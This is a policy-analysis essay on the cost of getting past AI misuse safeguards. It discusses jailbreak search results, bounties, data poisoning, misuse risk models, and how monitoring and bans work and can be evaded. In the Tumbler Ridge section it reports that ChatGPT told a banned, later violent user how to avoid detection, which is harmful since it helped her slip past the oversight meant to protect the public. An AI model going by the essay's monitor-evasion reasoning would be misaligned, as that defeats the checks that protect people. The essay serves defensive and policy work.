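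Scoring errors may also have hidden some successes. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that their automated scorer had missed 24% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the scorer missed a third of successes evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses were probably not that even, since the scorer did recognise the biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking of the models. They did not check whether the answers were accurate.

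### What it means when a search finds nothing

A search that finds no jailbreak can still set a lower bound on the cost of finding one by the same method. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Someone choosing attacks at random from the same pool would then need at least 330 attempts on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of an attempt gives the lower bound in dollars. Timm and colleagues found that estimating the cost in other ways changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models.

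The bound applies only to the attacks in the pool, and many of those could still work. FAR.AI's software can produce more than 100 million combinations. If just under 3 in 1,000 of them worked on a model, the search would have missed close to 300,000 working jailbreaks. The study also left out a class of automated attacks that are often more powerful and more expensive, and it did not count jailbreaks that work only for a narrow set of requests.

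Testers got different results on GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, but FAR.AI found none in the week of 13 July. The two teams were not testing quite the same system, because OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks UK AISI reported. But UK AISI expected further work to turn up similar attacks. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), the latter of whom runs FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

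The $14,000 figure is best read as evidence that this model resists someone who combines familiar attacks without much skill. It is much weaker evidence of what a specialist would have to spend.

### Developers' tests and bounties

Developers also search for weaknesses, on a scale that few outsiders could match. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. UK AISI found more within hours, which suggests that spending on automated search is a poor measure of how hard a model is to break by other means.

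OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but the refusal rates don't measure how many hours or dollars a successful attack would take, because an attacker can keep trying and can choose attacks that the tests don't contain.

Using figures reported by developers, Bengio and colleagues found in their November 2025 update that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success. The figure covers prompt-injection attacks, which the update describes broadly as inputs designed to get around safeguards, so it does not mean that half of all attempts to get help with a weapon would succeed within ten tries. The success rate had been falling slightly.

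The same update cites some evidence that the resources needed to get around safeguards are falling relative to those needed to build and maintain them. Its main example is an attack in which someone plants as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data. Poisoning training data is a different task from jailbreaking a finished product, and UK AISI's biology results show that experts now need more time to jailbreak at least some hosted models.

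Some companies pay outsiders who find ways past their models' safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions in a new conversation without triggering its moderation system. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The offer covered only one of the products in which the model was available.

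An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that a safeguard is hard to break if more specialists tried and spent longer on it. The size of the prize also matters, because someone who expects to work 100 hours for a one-in-ten chance of $25,000 would earn an average of $25 an hour, and many specialists can earn more elsewhere. Outsiders often can't find out how hard people tried, because OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their biological and chemical programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements can prevent a participant from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it.

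### When one person's jailbreak becomes everyone's

All these figures are for finding a jailbreak, which usually takes much longer than using one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating cyber jailbreaks that gives separate scores for how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

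Suppose a specialist spends seven hours finding a jailbreak that anyone can then apply in ten minutes. If he publishes it and 99 other people use it, the average time per user falls to about 14 minutes. More importantly, those 99 people do not need his skill. They can each apply the jailbreak in ten minutes until the developer blocks it, so the speed of the fix matters as much as the seven hours spent finding it.

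If a specialist sells a jailbreak, the price may keep out casual users but not people with money and a serious purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may have reason to sell jailbreaks on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Researchers unhappy with how companies treat their reports sometimes publish their findings on social media.

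Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Companies set their own timetables for fixes, and the public mostly can't see how long they take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish this information, among other things. The known cases give little reason to assume that fixes always come quickly. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. OpenAI made several updates after UK AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reports. UK AISI also succeeded in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, so publication alone does not guarantee a fix.

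A fix may also block only the exact attack the developer has seen. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from the internet to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The ideas behind these prompts often still work in a new form, and most of the components in FAR.AI's toolkit came from such ideas. After a patch, a novice who can only copy prompts loses access, but someone who understands the idea may be able to adapt it.

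Google does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks and has said that such problems require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, publishing a jailbreak could sometimes leave a model better defended, once the developer has acted on it.

A fix at one company may not reach the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are part of an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but the non-disclosure agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about an attack that works on both.

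Publishing a jailbreak widely helps more unskilled people but makes the developer more likely to notice it. A jailbreak kept within a small group will probably last longer, but it helps only members and people who can pay them for it. How useful a short-lived jailbreak is also depends on the project. Someone who wants written instructions can collect them in one session. But months of laboratory work will raise problems that an attacker could not have asked about in advance, so he may need a new jailbreak each time the developer blocks the old one. OpenAI relies on this in its biological safeguards, expecting repeated refusals and bans to hinder attackers even if they sometimes get an answer.

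### Which attackers these costs exceed

Getting biological help from the best-defended hosted models probably takes more effort than casual users will make. Few merely curious people will spend seven hours on it, and most would not know how to use the time. The same safeguards probably also stop many serious novices, who lack the skill to get past them, as long as no working jailbreak is public. Neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI timed real novices, so this conclusion relies on UK AISI's expectation about novices and FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert attacks.

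A novice needs much less effort to get past the safeguards on a weakly defended model. FAR.AI estimates that he could find the public building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes, although he would still have to combine them without FAR.AI's software. He can also go to another provider when one model refuses. Even the best safeguards may matter little for many ordinary criminals, because a fraudster with an expert's help or a published attack would probably face something closer to the ten-minute figure for harmful requests outside biology.

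Skilled groups and states have enough time and money to get past safeguards in every case measured so far. Six or seven hours is less than one working day for a specialist, and $14,000 is little compared with the millions that Aum Shinrikyo was prepared to spend. Such a group might have to find new jailbreaks repeatedly during a long project, but a team with the right specialists could manage that if each takes a few hours. For these attackers, premise 3 of the argument against safeguards is well supported with respect to time and money. Being identified could harm them much more, and is a particular risk over the hundreds of exchanges that a serious cyberattack may require.

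## How many would-be attackers an added cost turns away

The hours a safeguard adds matter only relative to how long an attacker would otherwise keep going and how long the whole project takes. The counterclaim about the margin depends on this comparison. No experiment on real attackers can settle it, so the estimates come from modelling, and most of the inputs are expert judgement.

### The model by Clymer and colleagues

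*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question most explicitly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant below a chosen threshold. The safety case covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route.

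They calculate the risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year (not the cost of an alternative, as earlier), and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds. The integral multiplies the share of attackers who would invest each length of time by their chance of success and adds up the results, which gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying this by *a* gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage a year.

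Clymer and colleagues apply the formula to three situations and change only the success curve *p*(*t*). The curve is *p*_none without an AI assistant, *p*_pre with an assistant that answers everything, and *p*_post with an assistant that has safeguards. (Their printed equation for the risk without AI contains *p*_pre, but their definitions require *p*_none.) The uplift from the assistant with safeguards is the risk with it minus the risk without any assistant.

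Safeguards enter the model as lost time:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *Q* harmful requests a week needs *r*/*Q* weeks to make *r* requests. He spends extra time *E*(*r*) evading safeguards to get those *r* answers. After a total time of *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), he has the same chance of success as he would have had after *r*/*Q* weeks with an unguarded assistant.

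For example, suppose a project takes 26 weeks with an unguarded assistant and the attacker makes three requests each working day, or 390 in all. If he spends an average of 80 minutes per request evading the safeguards, they add 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work, and the project takes 39 weeks instead of 26. If he uses a universal jailbreak that keeps working, *E*(*r*) jumps by the time needed to find the jailbreak and then hardly rises with further requests.

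A developer can estimate *E*(*r*) by experiment. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team, meaning people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get the model to answer them. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets answered against the time spent. Banning the testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better than novices at getting past the safeguards, free to start with the easiest requests, and well paid for succeeding, because the measured times should then be lower than a real novice's.

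The hours that UK AISI has published are single points on curves like these. No such experiment exists for *f*(*t*), the time people are willing to invest, so Clymer and colleagues would estimate it by surveying experts. They call the whole construction "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### The tail of the distribution

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *f*(*t*). Suppose a project takes 52 weeks without AI and 26 with an unguarded assistant, and people succeed if and only if they put in the required time. Those who start are willing to spend ten weeks on average, but very different patterns of giving up can produce that average.

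In an exponential distribution, the chance that someone still working will quit in the next week stays the same over time. With a mean of ten weeks, just under 10% of those remaining quit each week. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of quitting falls over time. With an exponent of 1.5, the share of people who last at least *t* weeks is proportional to *t*^(−1.5). About 5.5% of those still working after 26 weeks quit in the next week, and this falls to 2.8% after a year. The time people persist therefore has a heavy tail, like the record of terrorist attacks discussed earlier.

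| Situation (invented) | Weeks needed | Finishers per 10,000 starters, exponential | Finishers per 10,000 starters, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 52 | 55 | 162 |
| Unguarded assistant | 26 | 743 | 459 |
| Safeguards add 7 hours once | 26.2 | 730 | 454 |
| Safeguards add 7 hours every week | 30.6 | 471 | 360 |
| Safeguards add 13 weeks | 39 | 202 | 250 |

Adding thirteen weeks to an attack reduces the number of successes by 73% if attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution and by 46% if it follows a Pareto distribution. Adding seven hours reduces it by 1.7% and 1.0%, respectively. UK AISI's experts needed roughly seven hours to get past the safeguards on one of the better-defended models. That is less than 1% of a 26-week project, so it will deter few people who have already decided to spend that long on an attack.

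A safeguard that experts can defeat in a day therefore deters few people from a long project, unless novices take far longer or have to keep repeating the work. Both are plausible, since UK AISI expects novices to be much slower and patches can force an attacker to find a new way around the safeguard. If the attacker has to spend another seven hours on evasion every week, successes fall by 37% in the exponential case and 21% in the Pareto case. Evasion would have to take 20 hours in every week of the project to add the full 13 weeks.

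The two distributions differ most when a developer wants to stop nearly everyone. To prevent nine successes in ten, safeguards would have to add 23 weeks if patience is exponential and 95 weeks if it is Pareto. The project's original length matters only in the Pareto case. If patience is exponential, adding 13 weeks stops 73% of the people who would otherwise have finished, however long the project already was. If it is Pareto, the same delay would stop only 28% of them on a project that already took a year, because people who last that long are unlikely to quit soon.

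There is a general reason to expect a heavy tail in how long people persist. Suppose each person has a constant weekly chance of quitting, but that chance varies from one person to another. The people most likely to quit tend to leave first, so over several months the remaining group is increasingly made up of people who rarely quit, and the overall rate of quitting falls. The argument about motivated actors relies on something like this process. It requires only that most people who get far enough to cause harm are determined, even if most who want to cause it are not.

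Limited money has the opposite effect. A novice with $30,000 who spends $1,000 a week on rent, food and materials runs out after 30 weeks. He could finish the 26-week project but not the 39-week one, even if he were willing to work on it for a decade. If many novices are in this position, an added 13 weeks could stop more of them than either distribution implies. The term "willingness to pay" is slightly misleading here, because how long a person can continue matters as well as how long he wants to.

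Some people would finish without any AI, as the first row of the table shows, and safeguards on a language model cannot stop them. An attacker who found a safeguard too burdensome would go back to working without the model, so his chance of success would not fall below what it was with no assistant. The equation for *p*_post ignores this limit. If we count only the additional successes due to the assistant, 13 added weeks remove 79% of them in the exponential case and 70% in the Pareto case. The gap between the two distributions is much smaller on this measure, because a heavy tail also means more people who would have succeeded anyway.

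### Attempts prevented and harm prevented

The table gives everyone who persists the same chance of success, but persistent people may also be more capable. For example, a hundred would-be attackers might include ninety who give up easily and have a 1% chance of success each, and ten who are persistent and have a 10% chance each. The ninety account for 0.9 expected successes and the ten for 1.0. A safeguard that stops just the ninety would reduce attempts by 90% but expected successes by only 47%.

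The value of that result depends on how else the groups differ. If each success by a persistent attacker does ten times as much damage, the safeguard prevents only 8% of the expected harm. The formula leaves out this possibility because it uses a single damage figure, *D*. Clauset and colleagues gave a simple explanation for the distribution of terrorist attacks in which severity grows with planning time. Under that explanation, *D* would be largest for the people whom added costs are least likely to stop.

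For the same hundred people, the opposite conclusion follows if the persistent ten would each have had an 8% chance of success without the language model and the other ninety only 0.1%. The model then adds 0.2 expected successes among the ten and 0.81 among the ninety. If successes in both groups are equally damaging, stopping the ninety from getting help removes 80% of the harm the model adds.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should mainly care about the additional harm that safeguards prevent, which their defenders tend to count. Critics tend to count the harm that remains, but that harm will happen either way. In this example, the defenders' case depends on the ninety having a real chance of success once they get help. If the model raised their chance from 0.1% only to 0.15%, it would add 0.045 expected successes among them, less than a quarter of what it adds among the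 persistent ten. The trial by Hong and colleagues found modest laboratory gains, so the smaller increase is hard to rule out for complete beginners using models from 2025.

### What the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false. They want the developer to make each one conservative, so that it errs on the side of overestimating risk. For the dispute over safeguards, it is more useful to ask whether an assumption understates how well safeguards work, which favours the argument, or overstates it, which favours the critics.

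The model has a fixed number of attempts per year, so a safeguard can shorten or spoil an attempt but cannot discourage anyone from starting. Some people presumably never begin because they expect a chatbot to refuse or report them. Leaving them out favours the argument. Attempts may also become more common when people hear that AI makes an attack feasible, and a reputation for strong safeguards might counteract some of that increase.

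Counting only the time an attacker loses also understates deterrence. In the example safety case, the developer may report a user to the police, but the formula counts a ban only as the hours needed to get a new account. Someone willing to spend another twenty weeks may still quit today if he thinks an analyst has read his messages. How much this fear deters him depends on his chance of being caught.

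Attempts are not independent, because attackers share jailbreaks. Correlation alone would not change expected damage, which is a sum over attempts, but one person's discovery also reduces *E*(*r*) for everybody who hears of it. If half the attackers in the example could get a working jailbreak from someone else for free, 13 added weeks would reduce successes by 36% in the exponential case instead of 73%. Estimates that overlook sharing therefore make safeguards look better than they are, which supports the critics. Clymer and colleagues try to account for sharing by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might.

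They also assume that the attacker makes the same requests in the same order as he would with an unguarded assistant, though a sensible attacker would adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to know is ordinary bioengineering. If nine in ten of the 390 requests look innocent enough to pass, and the other 39 still take an extra 80 minutes each, the safeguards add 52 hours instead of 520. In the exponential case, successes then fall by 12% instead of 73%. Assuming that the requests stay the same therefore favours the critics, and it may matter more than the shape of the tail.

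The fixed rate of requests also favours them, since an attacker with a short-lived jailbreak could immediately ask every question he can foresee.

These errors point in both directions, and we can't estimate their net effect well without measurements. Sharing seems the most dangerous for a developer, because it can remove most of the added work for many attackers at once. The safety case doesn't depend on preventing all sharing, though. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, because people in the middle of an attempt still had work to do. In the invented example, an attacker 30 weeks into the 39-week guarded project has made about as much progress as he would have in 20 unguarded weeks, so he would still need six more weeks after the safeguards failed.

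Because of that delay, Clymer and colleagues consider a one-month deadline for repairs short enough. If the developer cannot fix the safeguards in time, it can restrict access to the assistant. However, the three months come from example settings, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers. The developer must also learn of the jailbreak quickly and act on it. Clymer and colleagues do not resolve how to handle harms that take only days or a handful of requests, for which a month would be too slow.

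The calculation leaves out skilled groups because the safety case assumes that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices. A developer could not assume this if its model, without safeguards, could significantly help skilled groups, as Anthropic judged Mythos 5 could. The developer would need a different *f*(*t*) for people with salaries and colleagues, and a much smaller *E*(*r*).

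### What experts forecast for biology

Forecasters have estimated the overall effect of safeguards without working through each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. All participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

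The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that two sets of precautions were also in place. The precautions thus removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. Comparing the 0.4% with the 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario, would exaggerate the effect.

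Not all of this can be credited to safeguards on language models, because one of the two precautions was a legal requirement in major economies for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening works outside the language model, so it can stop a buyer whether the instructions came from a jailbroken chatbot, an open-weight model or a library. In the Clymer model, it lowers the chance of success with or without AI but doesn't change the evasion cost. The 0.4% covers both precautions together, so it doesn't show the effect of the safeguards alone.

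The other precaution went further than any single developer can. It combined measures against jailbreaking with a requirement that the most capable models be proprietary, so that nobody could download them. This removes the attacker's most convenient alternative and so, in the notation of the opening section, raises the cost of going elsewhere as well as the cost of evasion. The forecast is therefore compatible with the argument that safeguards on hosted models do little while comparable open models are available.

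The forecast levels themselves also warrant caution. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. But the modest gains that Hong and colleagues measured that summer suggest that high scores on a written test may add less risk than the forecasts supposed.

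In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after participants learned the trial's results and saw each other's answers. The results may explain the convergence, but people's estimates often converge when they see one another's, even without new evidence.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses tests of AI capability to estimate annual deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. It compares the author's estimates with those of six subject experts and five superforecasters. The report presents this mainly as a method and calls for better evidence for its assumptions.

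### Newer models of cyberattacks

Researchers have more data on cybercrime, but their risk models still contain little about persistence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success in several kinds of attack. The best current AI raised the chance in all but two of the risk models. One exception was espionage by the most capable class of attacker, which fits the suspicion that people who already know everything relevant gain least. The results assume that attackers can access such AI, so they correspond to *p*_pre in the Clymer model and do not show the effect of safeguards.

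Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include access as a factor in their estimates of cyberattack harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scale the result by how the developer releases the model. Public access over the internet counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1. They calculate $67.9 billion of additional harm a year from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026).

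About 73% of that comes from the two least skilled classes of attacker, through phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. This would be good news for safeguards, since low-skill criminals should be the easiest to put off, but the figure depends on the model's assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide a worldwide baseline of $500 billion among the types of attack, and they describe the dominance of low-skill crime as a modelling choice. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, which probably inflates the low-skill share most.

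The remaining 27% is still $18.25 billion. The reference point is $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents. To get below it, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access. Even if they stopped every low-skill attacker, they would still have to prevent about 95% of the additional harm from skilled ones. A developer could therefore turn away most would-be attackers while the additional harm stayed far above $1 billion a year.

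The scaling factors for release are the researchers' own guesses too. A single factor also groups together people who gave up, people the developer identified and banned, and people who never had a suitable account. To replace the guesses, Anterola and colleagues want independent audits of how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often attackers get past monitoring, and how often jailbreaks succeed. They give no estimate of total harm for biology because they consider the evidence too thin.

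## Detection, bans and prosecution

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still leaves a record of his questions with the developer. Defenders of safeguards use this to answer the argument about motivated actors. They say a developer needn't refuse such a person every time, as long as it is likely to catch him before he finishes. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard academic, argues that an attacker has to get an answer only once to beat refusals, but has to go unnoticed on every query to avoid detection. The essay accepts much of the original argument, since it expects anyone serious about building a weapon to look for help elsewhere when a model refuses. It concludes that finding this person matters more than refusing him.

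### The Redwood Research calculation

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris quantify the idea in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and wanted a plan that would work even if later models were no harder to jailbreak. They assume the attackers are a small team without top experts who need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to make a biological weapon.

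Under one proposal, the developer keeps dangerous biology out of its main model and offers a separate service to customers who need it. Customers have to prove who they are, for instance with a passport. Several monitoring models check the exchanges, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer permanently bans the customer and reports them to the FBI.

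Suppose the experts have time to read only one query in a thousand. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that each harmful query from a competent attacker has a 5% chance of ending up in that pile, and that he needs 100 queries. If the queries are independent, the chance that the experts see at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Even if the monitors miss 19 in 20 harmful queries, the developer will catch nearly every attacker. On average, an attacker's 20th harmful query would be the first to reach an expert.

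| Harmful queries needed | Chance of detection at 5% per query | Attackers out of 200 who finish undetected at 5% | Chance of detection at 1% per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 120 | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 15 | 39% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1 | 63% |

An attacker who needs only ten answers will probably finish undetected. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that a model might help by giving a few very good answers, such as a clever overall approach. They doubt that this would help much with bioterrorism but say the disagreement might depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about innocent-looking questions also applies, because only queries that look harmful count towards the total.

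Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, about one in a group of 200 would get through, and there is a 70% chance that at least one would. The Redwood Research essay says the developer should react to the first cases. If more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapons were open at once, the developer would have to shut the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. That should work if the attackers arrive over several years, but less well if they all start in the same month, because many could finish before the investigations began.

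The calculation also assumes that an expert recognises every harmful query he reads. If he recognises only half, the detection rate per query drops to 2.5% and the overall chance of detection to 92%, so about 16 of the 200 go undetected. Someone who asks all his questions in an afternoon may also finish before anyone reads the first suspicious one. The essay suggests pausing accounts that have several queries waiting for review. Without a pause, the developer may identify the attacker only after he has his answers, though the police could still arrest him before he uses them.

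### Evading the monitor every time

The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that each query has an independent chance of being detected. If that were true, an attacker who kept sending queries would eventually be caught. But someone who finds a way to phrase one request so that the monitors overlook it can probably phrase the next one the same way.

If 20 of the 200 attackers have a method that always evades detection and the other 180 face the 5% risk of detection per query, all 20 get through, along with about one of the others. The chance of detection falls from 99.4% to 89%, and longer projects don't restore it, because those 20 are as safe after a thousand queries as after a hundred. When attackers differ in how easy they are to detect, more of them escape than the average rate implies. For example, if half face a 10% risk per query and half face none, the average is still 5%,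 but half of them get through.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that their plan would fail if a user could both jailbreak the model and consistently get past the monitors. They hope to prevent this by varying the monitors. Some would see only the question, some only the answer, and others a version with parts missing or reworded. The threat of a ban also limits how often attackers can practise on the real system, but they can practise on an imitation built from open models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore want red teams to do the same. The service would pass if any team that made about 50 varied harmful requests had a very high chance of being detected. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 tested a similar combination of model and monitor.

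Monitoring has more room for error with cybercrime than with biological attacks. According to the Redwood Research essay, a biological attack might take only hundreds of queries, while the danger in cybercrime is that models make hacking cheaper for the thousands of people who already do it for a living. Limiting harmful queries to 100,000 in total might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, in which case a monitor that missed some criminals would still be useful.

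### Denial, punishment and incapacitation

Detection can help prevent an attack in ways other than the delay a ban causes. The attacker may give up because he expects to fail (denial) or because he fears the consequences (punishment). The police may also arrest him or take away his weapons. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it works whatever he believes or wants. A ban also incapacitates him, but only to the extent that he can't open another account or find equivalent help elsewhere.

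Offenders seem to be deterred more by a higher chance of getting caught than by a larger penalty, although a simple model of punishment multiplies the two, so that doubling either has the same effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the evidence for a deterrent effect is far more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. He noted that the evidence on certainty is almost exclusively about the chance of arrest, rather than what happens later in court. He saw little deterrent value in making long prison sentences longer.

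If Nagin's findings carry over to language models, better monitoring will deter more people than harsher laws against misusing AI. But his evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime and may not apply to people planning a massacre. Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. A 99.4% chance of detection doesn't deter someone who thinks nobody reads his chats. Developers have reason to keep their detection methods secret, but they can publicise arrests without explaining how the monitors work.

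An attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison, but he does have reason to fear being arrested before the attack, because that would prevent it. Likely detection can therefore still deter him through denial. Expecting a police raid in 1990 deterred Aum Shinrikyo in this way for a time. The police can still arrest an attacker who isn't deterred, provided somebody reports him.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

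On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had found and banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025.

The detection systems had worked in this case. Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI says it considered this but found no credible or imminent planning. Its rule for alerting the police at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT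 account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company also argued that reporting too many people does harm, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

After the ban, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account. An OpenAI vice-president told the Canadian government that she had evaded the systems meant to prevent this, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. The company found the account only after the police had publicly named her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on her chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026.

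It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, cites Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman as saying that the company declined to answer that question. Follman also reports that ChatGPT told her why the first account had attracted attention and how to avoid it in future. If the systems never flagged the second account, the misses were probably connected. If each harmful query had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 100 of them would all go unnoticed only about once in 170 cases.

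Detection prevents an attack only if the developer notices the attacker and tells the police, and the police are able to stop him. The overall chance is the product of the chances of each step. If the chance of detection is 99.4% and each of the other two steps has a 50% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the overall chance is about 25%. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the developer noticed the attacker but did not tell the police before the attack.

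A report to police might not have been enough to prevent the attack. Police already knew about the attacker's mental-health history and had taken guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A warning from OpenAI could have led officers to look at the household again, or they could have found no legal grounds to act. Tracy Vaillancourt, a specialist in youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to report "a missed opportunity".

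OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to contact them, which the company denies. British Columbia and the local school board also sued in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that their case relies on a duty to warn the police that no court has applied to an AI company.

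### What OpenAI now reports

After the attack, OpenAI promised to get better at recognising banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, describes the company's general procedure. Automated systems look for signs of misuse, and trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, the company disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones. Users can appeal. The company investigates a small share of cases in more detail, and it notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

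This is almost the same wording as the rule OpenAI applied in 2025, so most of the change must be in how the company interprets it. OpenAI says in the April document that a user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time for the company to see a credible risk. It also says it would report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account if it found the account today.

OpenAI said in October that it had made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by type of threat or country, and no count of arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old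 son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so the police must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter began. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

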